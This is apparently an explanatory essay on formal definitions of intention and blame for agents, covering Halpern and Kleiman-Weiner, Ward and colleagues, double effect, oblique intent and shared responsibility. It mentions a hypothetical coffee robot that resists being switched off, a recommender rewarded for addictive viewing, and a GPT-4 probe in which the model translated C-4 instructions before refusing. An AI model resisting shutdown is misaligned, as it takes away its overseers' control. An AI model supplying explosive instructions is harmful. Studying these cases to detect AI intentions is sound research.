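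Suppose the rescuer at the switch loses 1 for each death and 0.1 for the effort of throwing it. Throwing it scores −1.1 and leaving it scores −5. If the five were going to survive anyway, leaving it would score 0 and he would leave it, so he intends to affect whether they live. If the workman were going to die anyway, leaving it would score −6 and he would still throw it, so he does not intend that death. Now suppose the murderer gains 10 from the workman's death, doesn't care about the five, and loses the same 0.1 for effort. Throwing the switch scores 9.9. If the workman were going to die anyway, leaving it would score 10 and he would leave it, so he intends the death.

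Some agents have both motives. If the workman is about to blow up ten other people, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's agent intends both to kill him and to save the five. The same reasoning applies to a passer-by who would have thrown the switch for the five alone but gains 0.2 from the workman's death. That gain outweighs the effort, so he would throw the switch even if the five were saved in some other way. The definition therefore implies that he intends the death, though many people would probably call it a welcome side effect.

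### Which alternatives count

Kleiman-Weiner had earlier compared the chosen action with every alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a smaller reference set because of cases like the following. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each has overheads of 1. Programme 1 therefore scores 8 and programme 2 scores 6, so Daniel chooses programme 1.

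| What Daniel would get anyway | Score for doing nothing | Score for programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| The 5 schools | 5 | 9 |
| The 4 clinics | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 8 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the 5 schools is enough to make Daniel switch to programme 2, which would then score 9. The definition then implies that he intends to support schools but not clinics, although he values them equally. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he would give up programme 1 only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this answer.

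Comparing an action only with doing nothing can miss one of the agent's motives. In another of their cases, an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or save George and keep his shoes clean. He values each life saved at 10, ruined shoes at −10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. Saving George scores 9 and saving the other two scores 8.5, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. He also intends to keep his shoes clean if the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, so the modeller has to include that morally better option to detect this motive.

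Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set include the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which actions these are. The reference set is therefore open to the same disputes as a baseline, but it affects what the agent counts as having intended instead of how much harm it counts as having done.

Omissions raise a further problem. Suppose a man lets a child drown in order to inherit 100, and the effort of a rescue would subtract 1 from his score. Standing by scores 100. The reference set must contain something other than doing nothing, since that is what he did, so we compare standing by with a rescue attempt. If the child were going to die anyway, the attempt would score 99 and he would still stand by, so the definition implies that he does not intend the death. We can avoid this by making his effort a separate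 variable. The death and the saved effort then form a minimal set, and he intends both. The influence-diagram version has a similar difficulty, because if we delete the child from the diagram, the man still stays on the bank and his policy does not change.

### Effects the agent cannot influence

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues object to the third step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because it picks out the best result the agent considers possible, even if the agent cannot influence it. Their example is a video recommender that gets utility when users keep watching. It can show a user comedy, drama or something addictive, and the user watches if the video matches their taste or is addictive. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running. This gives the recommender the most utility, but the recommender cannot cause it.

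In a version with invented numbers, 8 of 10 users are awake and worth 1 each if they watch, while the 2 who fall asleep are worth 2 each. Showing everyone addictive videos scores 8 + 4 = 12. A blank screen would score 4, all from the sleepers. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends to affect what users do. Because the best possible result is a sleeping user with the app running, it intends users to fall asleep and does not intend the awake users to watch.

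Ward and colleagues define intention for particular outcomes in particular settings, where a setting is one assignment of values to the exogenous variables. An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcome of *O* in setting *e* if:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that contains *O*, and for each variable in *Y* a set of settings. The settings for *O* include *e*.
2. If each variable in *Y* were going to take, in its chosen settings, the value that π would give it, some policy π̂ in the reference set would do at least as well as π. In symbols, E_π[Σ*U*] ≤ E_π̂[Σ*U*(*Y*_π | *W*)], where *W* stands for all the chosen settings.
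3. No smaller choice of variables or settings meets the second condition.

Guaranteeing that every awake user watches raises the blank screen's score from 4 to 12, so the recommender intends them to watch. The sleepers would have fallen asleep with the app running anyway, so guaranteeing what they do adds nothing to that score, and the third condition leaves them out.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, in Halpern's sense, according to the agent's own model of the world. Their further inference, that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did, is too strong when there is a backup. Suppose the assassin Sassan knows that Baxter will shoot Victim if Sassan does not. Victim's death is worth 10 to Sassan, but he is fond of Baxter and would lose 20 if Baxter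 had to shoot. The effort of shooting subtracts 1. Sassan therefore gets 9 if he shoots and −10 if he does not. If he holds back, guaranteeing the death alone leaves him at −10, because Baxter still shoots, and guaranteeing only that Baxter holds his fire leaves him at 0, because Victim lives. Guaranteeing both gives him 10, more than he gets by shooting, so the two form a minimal set. By the definition, Sassan intentionally causes the death, which seems right, although Victim would have died anyway. The theorem still holds because Halpern's test allows us to hold fixed that Baxter did not shoot.

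A second result lets us rule out some intentions from the causal graph alone. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to something it values. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, the payment lies on such a path, but the damage to the car does not if Bob doesn't care about it. Any graph with such a path can be given numbers that make the agent intend the outcome, but other numbers may not. The rescuer at the switch cares about the workman, so the workman's death lies on a path to his utility, and ruling out that he intends it requires the numbers as well as the graph.

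Tom Everitt and colleagues had already found the same graphical test for instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if it would gain or lose by being able to choose how its decision affects that variable separately from the decision's other effects. Ward and colleagues illustrate the connection with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot needs beans and a working espresso machine, and it needs to stay switched on. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip the step that secures it. If it resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee, it therefore intends to stay on as a means to fetching it.

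### Testing intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, for systems whose utilities and beliefs are unknown. An observer holds an outcome at the value the agent's policy would give it and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller change to the world would have made it do so, the agent behaviourally intends the outcome.

The two versions agree if the agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every such change to its environment and switches to the alternative whenever the two policies tie. An agent that kept its old policy in a tie out of habit would seem not to intend an outcome that it did intend. The behavioural version can also attribute intentions to any system that adjusts to its surroundings, presumably including a thermostat. Ward and colleagues think this version is more appropriate the better we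 can model the system as a utility maximizer.

Ward and colleagues first applied this definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues concluded that the agent did not intend to get the coin, because guaranteeing it the coin did not change its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so they concluded that it did intend to get the coin. Checking every combination of outcomes was not feasible, so the first result strictly shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

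Ward and colleagues also ran demonstrations on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended an aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek emergency help.

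In another demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, so it did not intend the user to say "apple". In a version where the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had.

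In the last demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the test it had intended to teach him how to make explosives, which is hard to accept.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach him, just as the nephew who ran over a pedestrian did not intend to kill his uncle. Or it may have recognized their purpose from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the explosive, in which case it may have intended to teach him. A further request that mentioned C-4 without claiming any knowledge could test whether the name alone makes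 GPT-4 refuse.

This problem affects the other demonstrations too. Unlike an intervention in a causal model, a sentence added to a prompt only reports that something is true, and it may change what the model believes about the user or the request. The heart attack result could mean that GPT-4 wanted the user to get help, or that it considered aspirin safer with an ambulance on the way. Each demonstration compared only a few replies, and Ward and colleagues counted a difference in meaning as a change of policy. Anyone repeating the test on a newer model would need many prompts and a measure of how much the replies vary when nothing relevant changes.

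### Agents in uncertain surroundings

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) also uses "what if" questions, but varies the circumstances instead of guaranteeing the effect. Its example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on an icy road, where a parked truck blocks the car's view.

Along the car's actual route, the intention quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18, because the ice and the truck left the car little control. Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw no conclusion when agency is below 0.5, so their program generated similar scenarios, varying the amount of ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there, and averaged the results. When agency is high enough, they count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They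 compared three versions of the car.

| Car | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The method also has something like a reference set, since it excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Otherwise the safest policy might be to stay parked, and ordinary driving would look more dangerous by comparison.

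This method does not require anyone to guarantee a collision or know what the car values, but it does need an accurate model of the road and the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that it gives no access to the car's beliefs, so they claim only to find evidence of intention. A car that was in a hurry and ignored pedestrians could also get a fairly high quotient. Ward and colleagues' test might distinguish this car from one that was trying to hit someone, because guaranteeing the collision would not change how the hurried car drives.

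### Learners that do not plan

Many trained agents never consider what would happen if they acted differently. A model-free reinforcement learner has no model of its environment, so it learns by trial and error which action to take in each state, and after training it looks up the action. It seems odd to say that such an agent intends anything, since it can't predict the effects of what it does.

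Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free reinforcement learning agents can have intentions. They compare the agents' behaviour to System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and note that people do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. They also apply a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, under which a person acts with the intention of causing a result if she wants the result, believes her action might cause it, and acts because of that belief. On their account, an agent that is rewarded for a result can be said to want it. If an action led to that result more often than the alternatives did, training made the agent more likely to choose that action, and this history takes the place of the belief.

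Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. They consider another test of Duff's, under which an agent intends an action's effects if it would regard the action as a failure without them. Some learners estimate how much future reward to expect, so an observer could look for something like disappointment when an effect does not occur. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. To explain the agent's intentions, an investigator would need a model of that environment, because the agent has none.

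A fixed policy can respond to a guaranteed effect only if the guarantee shows up in what the agent observes. We could instead apply the counterfactual test to training, asking what the agent would have learned if the effect had been guaranteed throughout, rather than changing the world afterward. A recommender trained on users who always watch would have had no reason to learn to show addictive videos, so by this test the actual recommender intended users to watch.

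But applied this way, the test gives a different result for the first CoinRun agent. If it had received its coin at the start of every training level, it would have had no reason to learn to run to the right, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Yet after training, it ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was. Applying the test to the training shows which rewards shaped the agent, which might help to decide whether its developers were at fault. Someone predicting what the agent will do in a new level should test the trained agent instead.

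## How finely to describe what an agent intends

Every counterfactual test of intention starts with a list of effects and determines which of them the agent acts to secure. Describing the same events with a finer list can change the result.

Terror Bomber bombs a school to make the enemy surrender. Jonathan Bennett argued that the bomber does not need the children to be dead, only to seem dead until the surrender. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) argue in *Quinn on Double Effect* that his plan would not suffer if the victims miraculously came back to life after the war. If he intends only what the plan strictly requires, he intends no deaths, and the doctrine of double effect treats him like Strategic Bomber. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that a person's death is very rarely necessary, in this strict sense,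 for anything an agent wants. On this reading, the doctrine would condemn almost nothing.

The obvious reply is that Terror Bomber has to make the children seem dead somehow, and he does it by killing them. Delaney (2006) notes in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* that he could have used holograms and did not. He also intends the deaths under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because he would not carry out the raid if the children were going to die anyway. Suppose victory is worth 100 to him, the deaths −10 and the effort of the raid −1, so that the raid scores 89. If the children were going to die anyway, they would seem dead and the enemy would surrender without the raid, so staying at home would score 90.

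Mark Johnston invented a case that this reply does not cover. The enemy's leaders are in an impregnable fortress, where their only information comes from screens showing whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. They will surrender if they see such an explosion, so the attackers bomb a small town. The deaths do not help cause the surrender. With the same numbers, if the deaths were guaranteed either way, the attackers would get −10 by holding back, so they would still bomb the town. The definition therefore implies that they do not intend the deaths. The same equations describe Strategic Bomber's raid, because there too the deaths and the victory are separate effects of the explosion.

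### Two models of the loop case

In Thomson's loop case, the side track curves back and rejoins the main track ahead of the five, so a diverted trolley would still kill them if the man on the side track were not heavy enough to stop it. Thomson thought the passer-by may still pull the lever, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that people typically find doing so less permissible than in the switch case.

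They model the case in two ways. Let *A* be 1 if the agent pulls the lever, *H* be 1 if the trolley hits the man, *D* be 1 if he dies, and *S* be 1 if the trolley stops before reaching the five.

- Hit and death separate: *H* = *A*, *D* = *H*, *S* = *H*
- One variable for both: *D* = *A*, *S* = *D*

Suppose each death lowers the agent's score by 1 and pulling the lever lowers it by 0.1. The agent then scores −1.1 for pulling the lever in both models. The table shows its score for not pulling it.

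| What would happen anyway | Hit and death separate | One variable for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | −5 |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 | |
| The man dies | −6 | −1 |
| The trolley stops | 0 | 0 |

The agent intends an effect if it belongs to a minimal set of effects that, if guaranteed, would make leaving the lever alone at least as good as pulling it. In the first model, he intends to hit the man and stop the trolley, but not to kill the man, because guaranteeing the hit is enough without the death. In the second model, he intends the death. A program that forbids intended deaths would let him pull the lever in the first model but not in the second, although the events, his options and his values are the same in both.

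Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. They accept that intention is "very much model dependent".

Adding detail to a model does not always change what the agent intends. If we add a variable between the hit and the trolley stopping, for the man's body absorbing the trolley's momentum, the agent still intends the hit. Giving the hit its own variable does change the answer, because it moves the death off the causal path to the goal and onto a side branch. A modeller can do this with almost any harm, because an event just before the harm usually brings about the goal. Delaney warns against "backsolving", which means deciding first that an act is wrong and then classifying its harm as intended. A modeller who picks variables to get the expected verdict is doing the same thing.

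### Harms that come with the means

FitzPatrick (2006) discusses one repair in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, which is that an agent who intends a means also intends anything it constitutes. This seems to work for Foot's trapped explorers, because the man's death consists in his being blown into small pieces. But a man hit by a trolley can die an hour later in hospital. The hit causes his death without constituting it, so in the loop case the agent would probably still intend only the hit.

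Bennett half-heartedly suggested another test, quoted by Delaney, on which a harm is bound to the means if an ordinary person would find it inconceivable to have one without the other. We can imagine bombs precise enough to spare the people next to a factory, but we have no idea how anyone could restore people who have been blown to pieces. The test therefore counts against Terror Bomber and the explorers, but it does not help with the loop case, because it is easy to imagine someone surviving a collision with a trolley.

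Delaney prefers Foot's looser idea that some effects are too close to separate. On his account, a rational agent who intends one of them must also intend the other, even if it is useless to him and he regrets it. Delaney applies this to the explorers and to Johnston's bombers, and it would presumably also imply that the agent in the loop case intends the man's death. He admits that nobody has made closeness a precise standard, so he endorses it only with reservations. For example, he thinks that tuna fishermen who cast nets over dolphins to catch the tuna underneath intend to harm the dolphins, but he says that reasonable people can disagree.

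Appealing to closeness can also rule out too much. McMahan describes someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say she may intend only to incapacitate him while foreseeing that he will die. But if killing civilians is too close to making them seem dead to count as merely foreseen, then killing the attacker is probably too close to incapacitating him.

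### Involving the victim

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the question of whether the agent intends the harm itself. His version of double effect asks whether the agent deliberately involves someone in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and whether the involvement harms them. Quinn calls harming someone in this way direct agency, and holds that it needs a stronger justification than harm that comes about in other ways. Terror Bomber's act is direct agency because he needs his bombs to hit the children, whether or not he also needs them to die.

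Quinn's test gives the loop case the same answer in both models. Whether the agent needs the trolley to hit the man or needs the man to die, he uses the man to stop the trolley. In the switch case he needs only the trolley to change tracks. If *H* stood for the trolley taking the side track, and *S* for the five being safe, the first model's equations would also describe the switch case. So applying Quinn's test requires knowing which variables are about the man, and the equations don't contain that information.

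Fischer and colleagues found a case that Quinn's test gets wrong. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam there, so he gets Sam to leave by lying about some music at the coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack meets the test, because he deliberately involved Sam in something to further his purpose and harm came of it, but he is hardly the kind of agent that double effect is about. Quinn could require the harm to come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that was useful. That would exclude Jack, because Sam's absence from the library was useful and his drive was incidental. But it would also exclude Terror Bomber, because only the children's appearing to be dead is useful to him, and their actual deaths are incidental. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still needs a notion of closeness.

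McMahan objects to the role of rights in Quinn's test. Quinn applies the test only to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention, so that it does not condemn summoning someone for jury duty, which deliberately involves them in something that restricts their liberty. But suppose a nephew sends his rich uncle out in a storm to roll up the car windows, hoping for the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will kill him, and it does. Asking the uncle to go out violates no right, so the restricted test does not condemn the nephew.

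### What the agent accomplishes

Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, replaces what the agent intends with what the agent accomplishes. For example, an eccentric magnate promises to save a million lives through famine relief if you kill the first mammal you see in his zoo, and that mammal turns out to be the zookeeper. Even if you intended only to kill a mammal, you accomplished the death of a human being in carrying out your plan, because the mammal's death and the zookeeper's death are the same event. On Pruss's version of double effect, an act is intrinsically wrong on account of a death if the agent accomplishes that death.

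The account handles redescriptions of one event, but the hit and the death in the loop case are two events, a cause and its effect. Pruss finds the same difficulty in the case of throwing a bystander in front of a trolley, since the plan requires only that his body absorb the energy. He therefore adds that it is typically wrong to accomplish a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. In the switch case, the agent accomplishes only the trolley's change of track, which is dangerous only because someone happens to be there. The loop case should be treated like the case of the thrown bystander, because the plan includes the collision.

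| Account | Loop case | What a program would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Intends the hit, or the death, depending on the model | Which variables to use |
| FitzPatrick's repair | Probably intends only the hit | Which effects constitute which others |
| Bennett's test | Intends only the hit | What people find inconceivable |
| Delaney | Presumably intends the death | Which effects are too close to separate |
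| Quinn | Uses the man in a way that harms him | Which people each variable involves |
| Pruss | Accomplishes a grave danger to him | Which descriptions pick out the same event, and which events are dangerous in themselves |

In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless review the proposed solutions to the closeness problem and reject them. They argue that one can always describe an agent's intention finely enough to leave out the harm, even in the doctrine's standard examples. They take the repeated failures as strong evidence that the problem has no solution and that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm does not matter morally. They also doubt the doctrine's usual rationale, that we must not aim at evil, and prefer a related principle that does not depend on whether the agent intends harm. Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem* (2021) tries to answer the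 objection, while *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the objection's strongest form is a dilemma that nobody has solved.

### Oblique intent

Criminal courts cannot acquit a killer just because he needed his victims only to seem dead. English law deals with such excuses through oblique intent, which covers results the defendant did not aim at but foresaw as virtually certain.

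The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

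The Law Lords approved a stricter direction, under which the jury may not find the necessary intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this. Lord Steyn accepted that this test may rule out murder when a terrorist's bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, because the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain.

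Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adapts the idea to software. In a standard legal example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on board. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, shows that on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he intends the explosion and the payout but not the deaths. Ashton therefore adds a second kind of intent. Suppose an agent does *a* in order to bring about *y*, and let *C* be a threshold just below 1. The agent obliquely intends another result *x* if either

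P(*x* | *a*) > *C*  or  P(*x* | *a*, *y*) > *C*

The second condition covers unreliable plans. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the plan succeeds. The test uses only the agent's beliefs about what will happen, not its utilities, and an investigator may be able to read those beliefs from a program.

In the loop case, the man's death is certain if the agent pulls the lever, so the agent intends it, directly or obliquely, in both models. But the workman's death in the switch case is just as certain, so the agent obliquely intends that too. The same applies to Strategic Bomber and to the patient who expects her filling to hurt. A program that forbade obliquely intended harm would forbid every harm the agent was nearly sure of causing, which would erase the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm that double effect relies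 on.

Ashton's definition of direct intent has a similar problem. One of its clauses treats a result as the agent's aim if some other action was less likely to cause it. Taken literally, this clause makes the workman's death directly intended, because he would have lived if the agent had left the lever alone.

Courts can accept a broad notion of intent because intent is only one part of deciding guilt. Ashton notes that surgeons who knowingly cause great harm in a life-saving operation need other protection, such as double effect or a defence of necessity. The legal scholar J. C. Smith gave the example of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause terrible injuries. Smith proposed an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the kind of result they cause.

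The choice of variables can still affect the verdict. Pruss mentions a manufacturer who knows that a few patients will die from a vaccine's side effects. Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine that kills one person in a million. Each patient is very unlikely to die, but the chance that somebody dies is about 99.995%. The manufacturer obliquely intends a death if the model has a variable for whether anyone dies, but not if it has only a separate variable for each patient.

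### A rule for choosing variables

A program could follow a rule that gives two effects separate variables whenever one could occur without the other. People sometimes survive collisions, so the rule would separate the hit from the death, and the agent in the loop case would not count as intending to kill. The rule therefore leads to the narrow reading, under which double effect rules out almost nothing.

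The opposite rule treats effects that nearly always occur together as one effect. Under this rule, the agent in the loop case intends the death. But the agent in the switch case also intends the workman's death, because the trolley's turn onto the side track and his death also occur together.

Ashton suggests grouping events that have the same causes and are either all good or all bad for the agent. This helps with a bomber who holds two insurance policies and would plant the bomb for either payout. It does not settle the loop case, where the man's death and the trolley's stopping have the same cause but opposite values, and the trolley hitting him has no value of its own. McDonald's rule requires a model to include variables that carry only part of one variable's influence on another. The hit carries all of the lever's influence on the death, so the rule does not seem to require including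 it.

A system that learned its variables from data would probably treat effects that always occurred together as a single variable. Whether it counted as intending the man's death could then depend on whether its data included anyone surviving a collision. It could instead learn from people which effects are too closely linked to treat as separate. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. A system trained on their answers would learn to base its judgments about intention partly on disapproval.

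Quinn's approach may be the easiest to write down in advance. Someone would label each variable with the people it directly involves, and the program would check whether it needs to affect anyone in a way that harms them. The labels do not depend on whether the hit and the death are one event or two. The check would flag jury duty as well as murder, so someone would have to specify which kinds of involvement need a special justification. It would probably miss Johnston's bombers, who need an explosion over a town and would get the same surrender if everyone had secretly left.

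## Degrees of blameworthiness

Tests of causation and intention usually give a yes-or-no answer. But people think one agent can deserve more blame than another for the same death, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent the degree of blame with a number from 0 to 1. Their measure combines how much more likely the agent made the outcome with how much the agent would have had to give up to do something else.

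Suppose an agent did *a* and could have done *a*′, and let φ be a bad outcome. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* for φ, relative to *a*′, is

δ × (*N* − max{0, *c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*)}) / *N*, where δ = max{0, P(φ | *a*) − P(φ | *a*′)}

Here *c* is the expected cost of an act to the agent, such as danger, effort or distress. The modeller picks the number *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. The agent's overall score for φ is the highest value over all the alternatives.

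In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. Doing nothing therefore has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth.

Now suppose that pulling the lever would burn the agent's hand, at a cost of 30. If *N* is 100, the discount is 70/100 and standing by scores 0.56. The score is 0.2 if *N* is 40 and 0.776 if *N* is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to depend on the situation and call the size of the discount "somewhat subjective". They use it for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The discount brings Bob's score close to 0 only if the modeller picks an *N* not much larger than the cost assigned to his life.

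### The switch and the drowning stranger

Suppose throwing the switch has zero cost. The passer-by who throws it raises the workman's probability of death from 0 to 1, so his degree of blameworthiness for that death is 1. If he leaves the switch alone, he scores 1 for the deaths of the five. The man who holds the stranger underwater also scores 1, as does the bystander who could have rescued the stranger at zero cost.

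Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the passer-by is fully blameworthy for the one death, and use a separate definition of intention to say that he did not intend it. They score each outcome on its own, as a prosecutor does when choosing charges, and give no rule for combining the scores.

Adding up the scores would not help. When acts have no cost, an agent's score for one person's death is the probability of that death under the chosen act minus its lowest probability under any available act. Those lowest probabilities don't depend on what the agent does, so the act with the smallest total is the one with the fewest expected deaths, which in the footbridge case means pushing the heavy man.

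Costs can give the two men in the drowning case different scores. If a rescue has a cost of 40 and *N* is 100, the bystander scores 0.6, while the killer could have held back at no cost and still scores 1. This agrees with Bennett, who thought that killing seems worse largely because helping tends to be more burdensome. But suppose a kidnapper will injure the killer, also at a cost of 40, unless he drowns the stranger. The killer then scores 0.6 too, whereas the doctrine of doing and allowing implies that the same injury excuses killing less than it excuses failing to rescue.

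### Praise and the default action

If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob's score for Tom's survival is 1, because he could have shot Tom. It would be odd to praise him for that. When assigning praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare the act only with a default action, typically doing nothing, and give praise only for outcomes the agent intended. Praise also rises with the cost of the act, but an agent who chose a needlessly costly act gets credit only for the least costly one that would have worked as well.

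Their printed formula doesn't quite do this. Suppose an act raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.5 and costs 20 more than the default, and let *M*, which corresponds to *N*, be 100. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 120/100 = 1.1, although they meant it to stay below 1. Replacing 120/100 with 20/100, which counts only the extra cost, would give 0.6.

If we used the default action for blame too, the bystander would score 0 for the stranger's death and the killer would still score 1. That would restore the difference between doing and allowing, but the measure would then need a baseline, with all the difficulties of choosing one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the original measure to games between several agents. It mentions that a modeller could give every decision a default such as "do nothing", but does not use this default in the measure.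 In the paper's example, a robot that moves quickly breaks an item with probability 1/3, while moving slowly would be safe and cost the same, so the robot's score is 1/3.

### Whose probabilities, and when

A drunk driver may honestly believe he is very unlikely to hit anyone. A doctor may believe a drug is safe because he never read the warning about patients with heart conditions. Both would have a degree of blameworthiness close to 0 if it were calculated from their own probabilities, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the calculation to use the probabilities the agent should have had. Someone must then decide what the agent ought to have known, which for the doctor depends on a professional duty to read the warning.

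The measure uses only the agent's beliefs from before the act. If driving drunk raises the chance of a death by five percentage points, the driver scores 0.05, discounted by the cost of getting home another way, whether he kills someone or arrives safely. Actual causation depends on what happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by Fiery Cushman in which judgements of how wrong an act was depended largely on the agent's state of mind, while judgements about punishment also depended on the result. They expect an autonomous agent choosing what to do to rely mainly on the measure of blameworthiness. An investigator would also need the test for actual causation.

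### Sharing responsibility

Joseph Halpern's earlier paper with Hana Chockler, *Responsibility and Blame*, covers outcomes that several people bring about together. It defines an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes has responsibility 1, because changing any one of them would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one vote, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that this matches, at least qualitatively, the way people allocate responsibility.

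They define an agent's degree of blame as the responsibility it should expect to have, given its beliefs. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that one of their rifles, they don't know which, has a live bullet and the rest have blanks. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each considers every rifle equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

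The measure gives strange results in the drowning case. If two men hold the stranger under and either could have drowned him alone, each has responsibility 1/2. If two bystanders could each have saved him, each has responsibility 1, because either rescue would have been enough. Each person in a crowd of a hundred such bystanders would also have responsibility 1. Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and that a moral judgement would need both.

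In a tragedy of the commons, every fisherman on a lake overfishes because each expects the others to do so and destroy the stock anyway. Each one's blameworthiness is then close to 0 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, though together they could have saved the fish. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) therefore score the group first, by how much it could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating, discounted by the cost of coordination. The group would score low if it were 100 fishermen with no common language, but close to 1 if a low-cost system of fines would have worked.

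They divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the amount by which their joining raises the group's score, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. If the 100 fishermen are all alike and the group scores 1, each gets 1/100.

Friedenberg and Halpern also analyze a committee of seven in which a bill needs four votes to pass. Five members vote no, so it fails. The first member believes that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that each person who applied social pressure, at a cost of 100, would have raised everyone's chance by 5 percentage points. The table compares her with members whose beliefs, costs or votes differ.

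| Member | Difference from the first member | Group's score | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None; changing her own vote would have cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | Changing her vote would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | Thinks pressure raises the chances by only 3 points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fifth | Thinks each colleague had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
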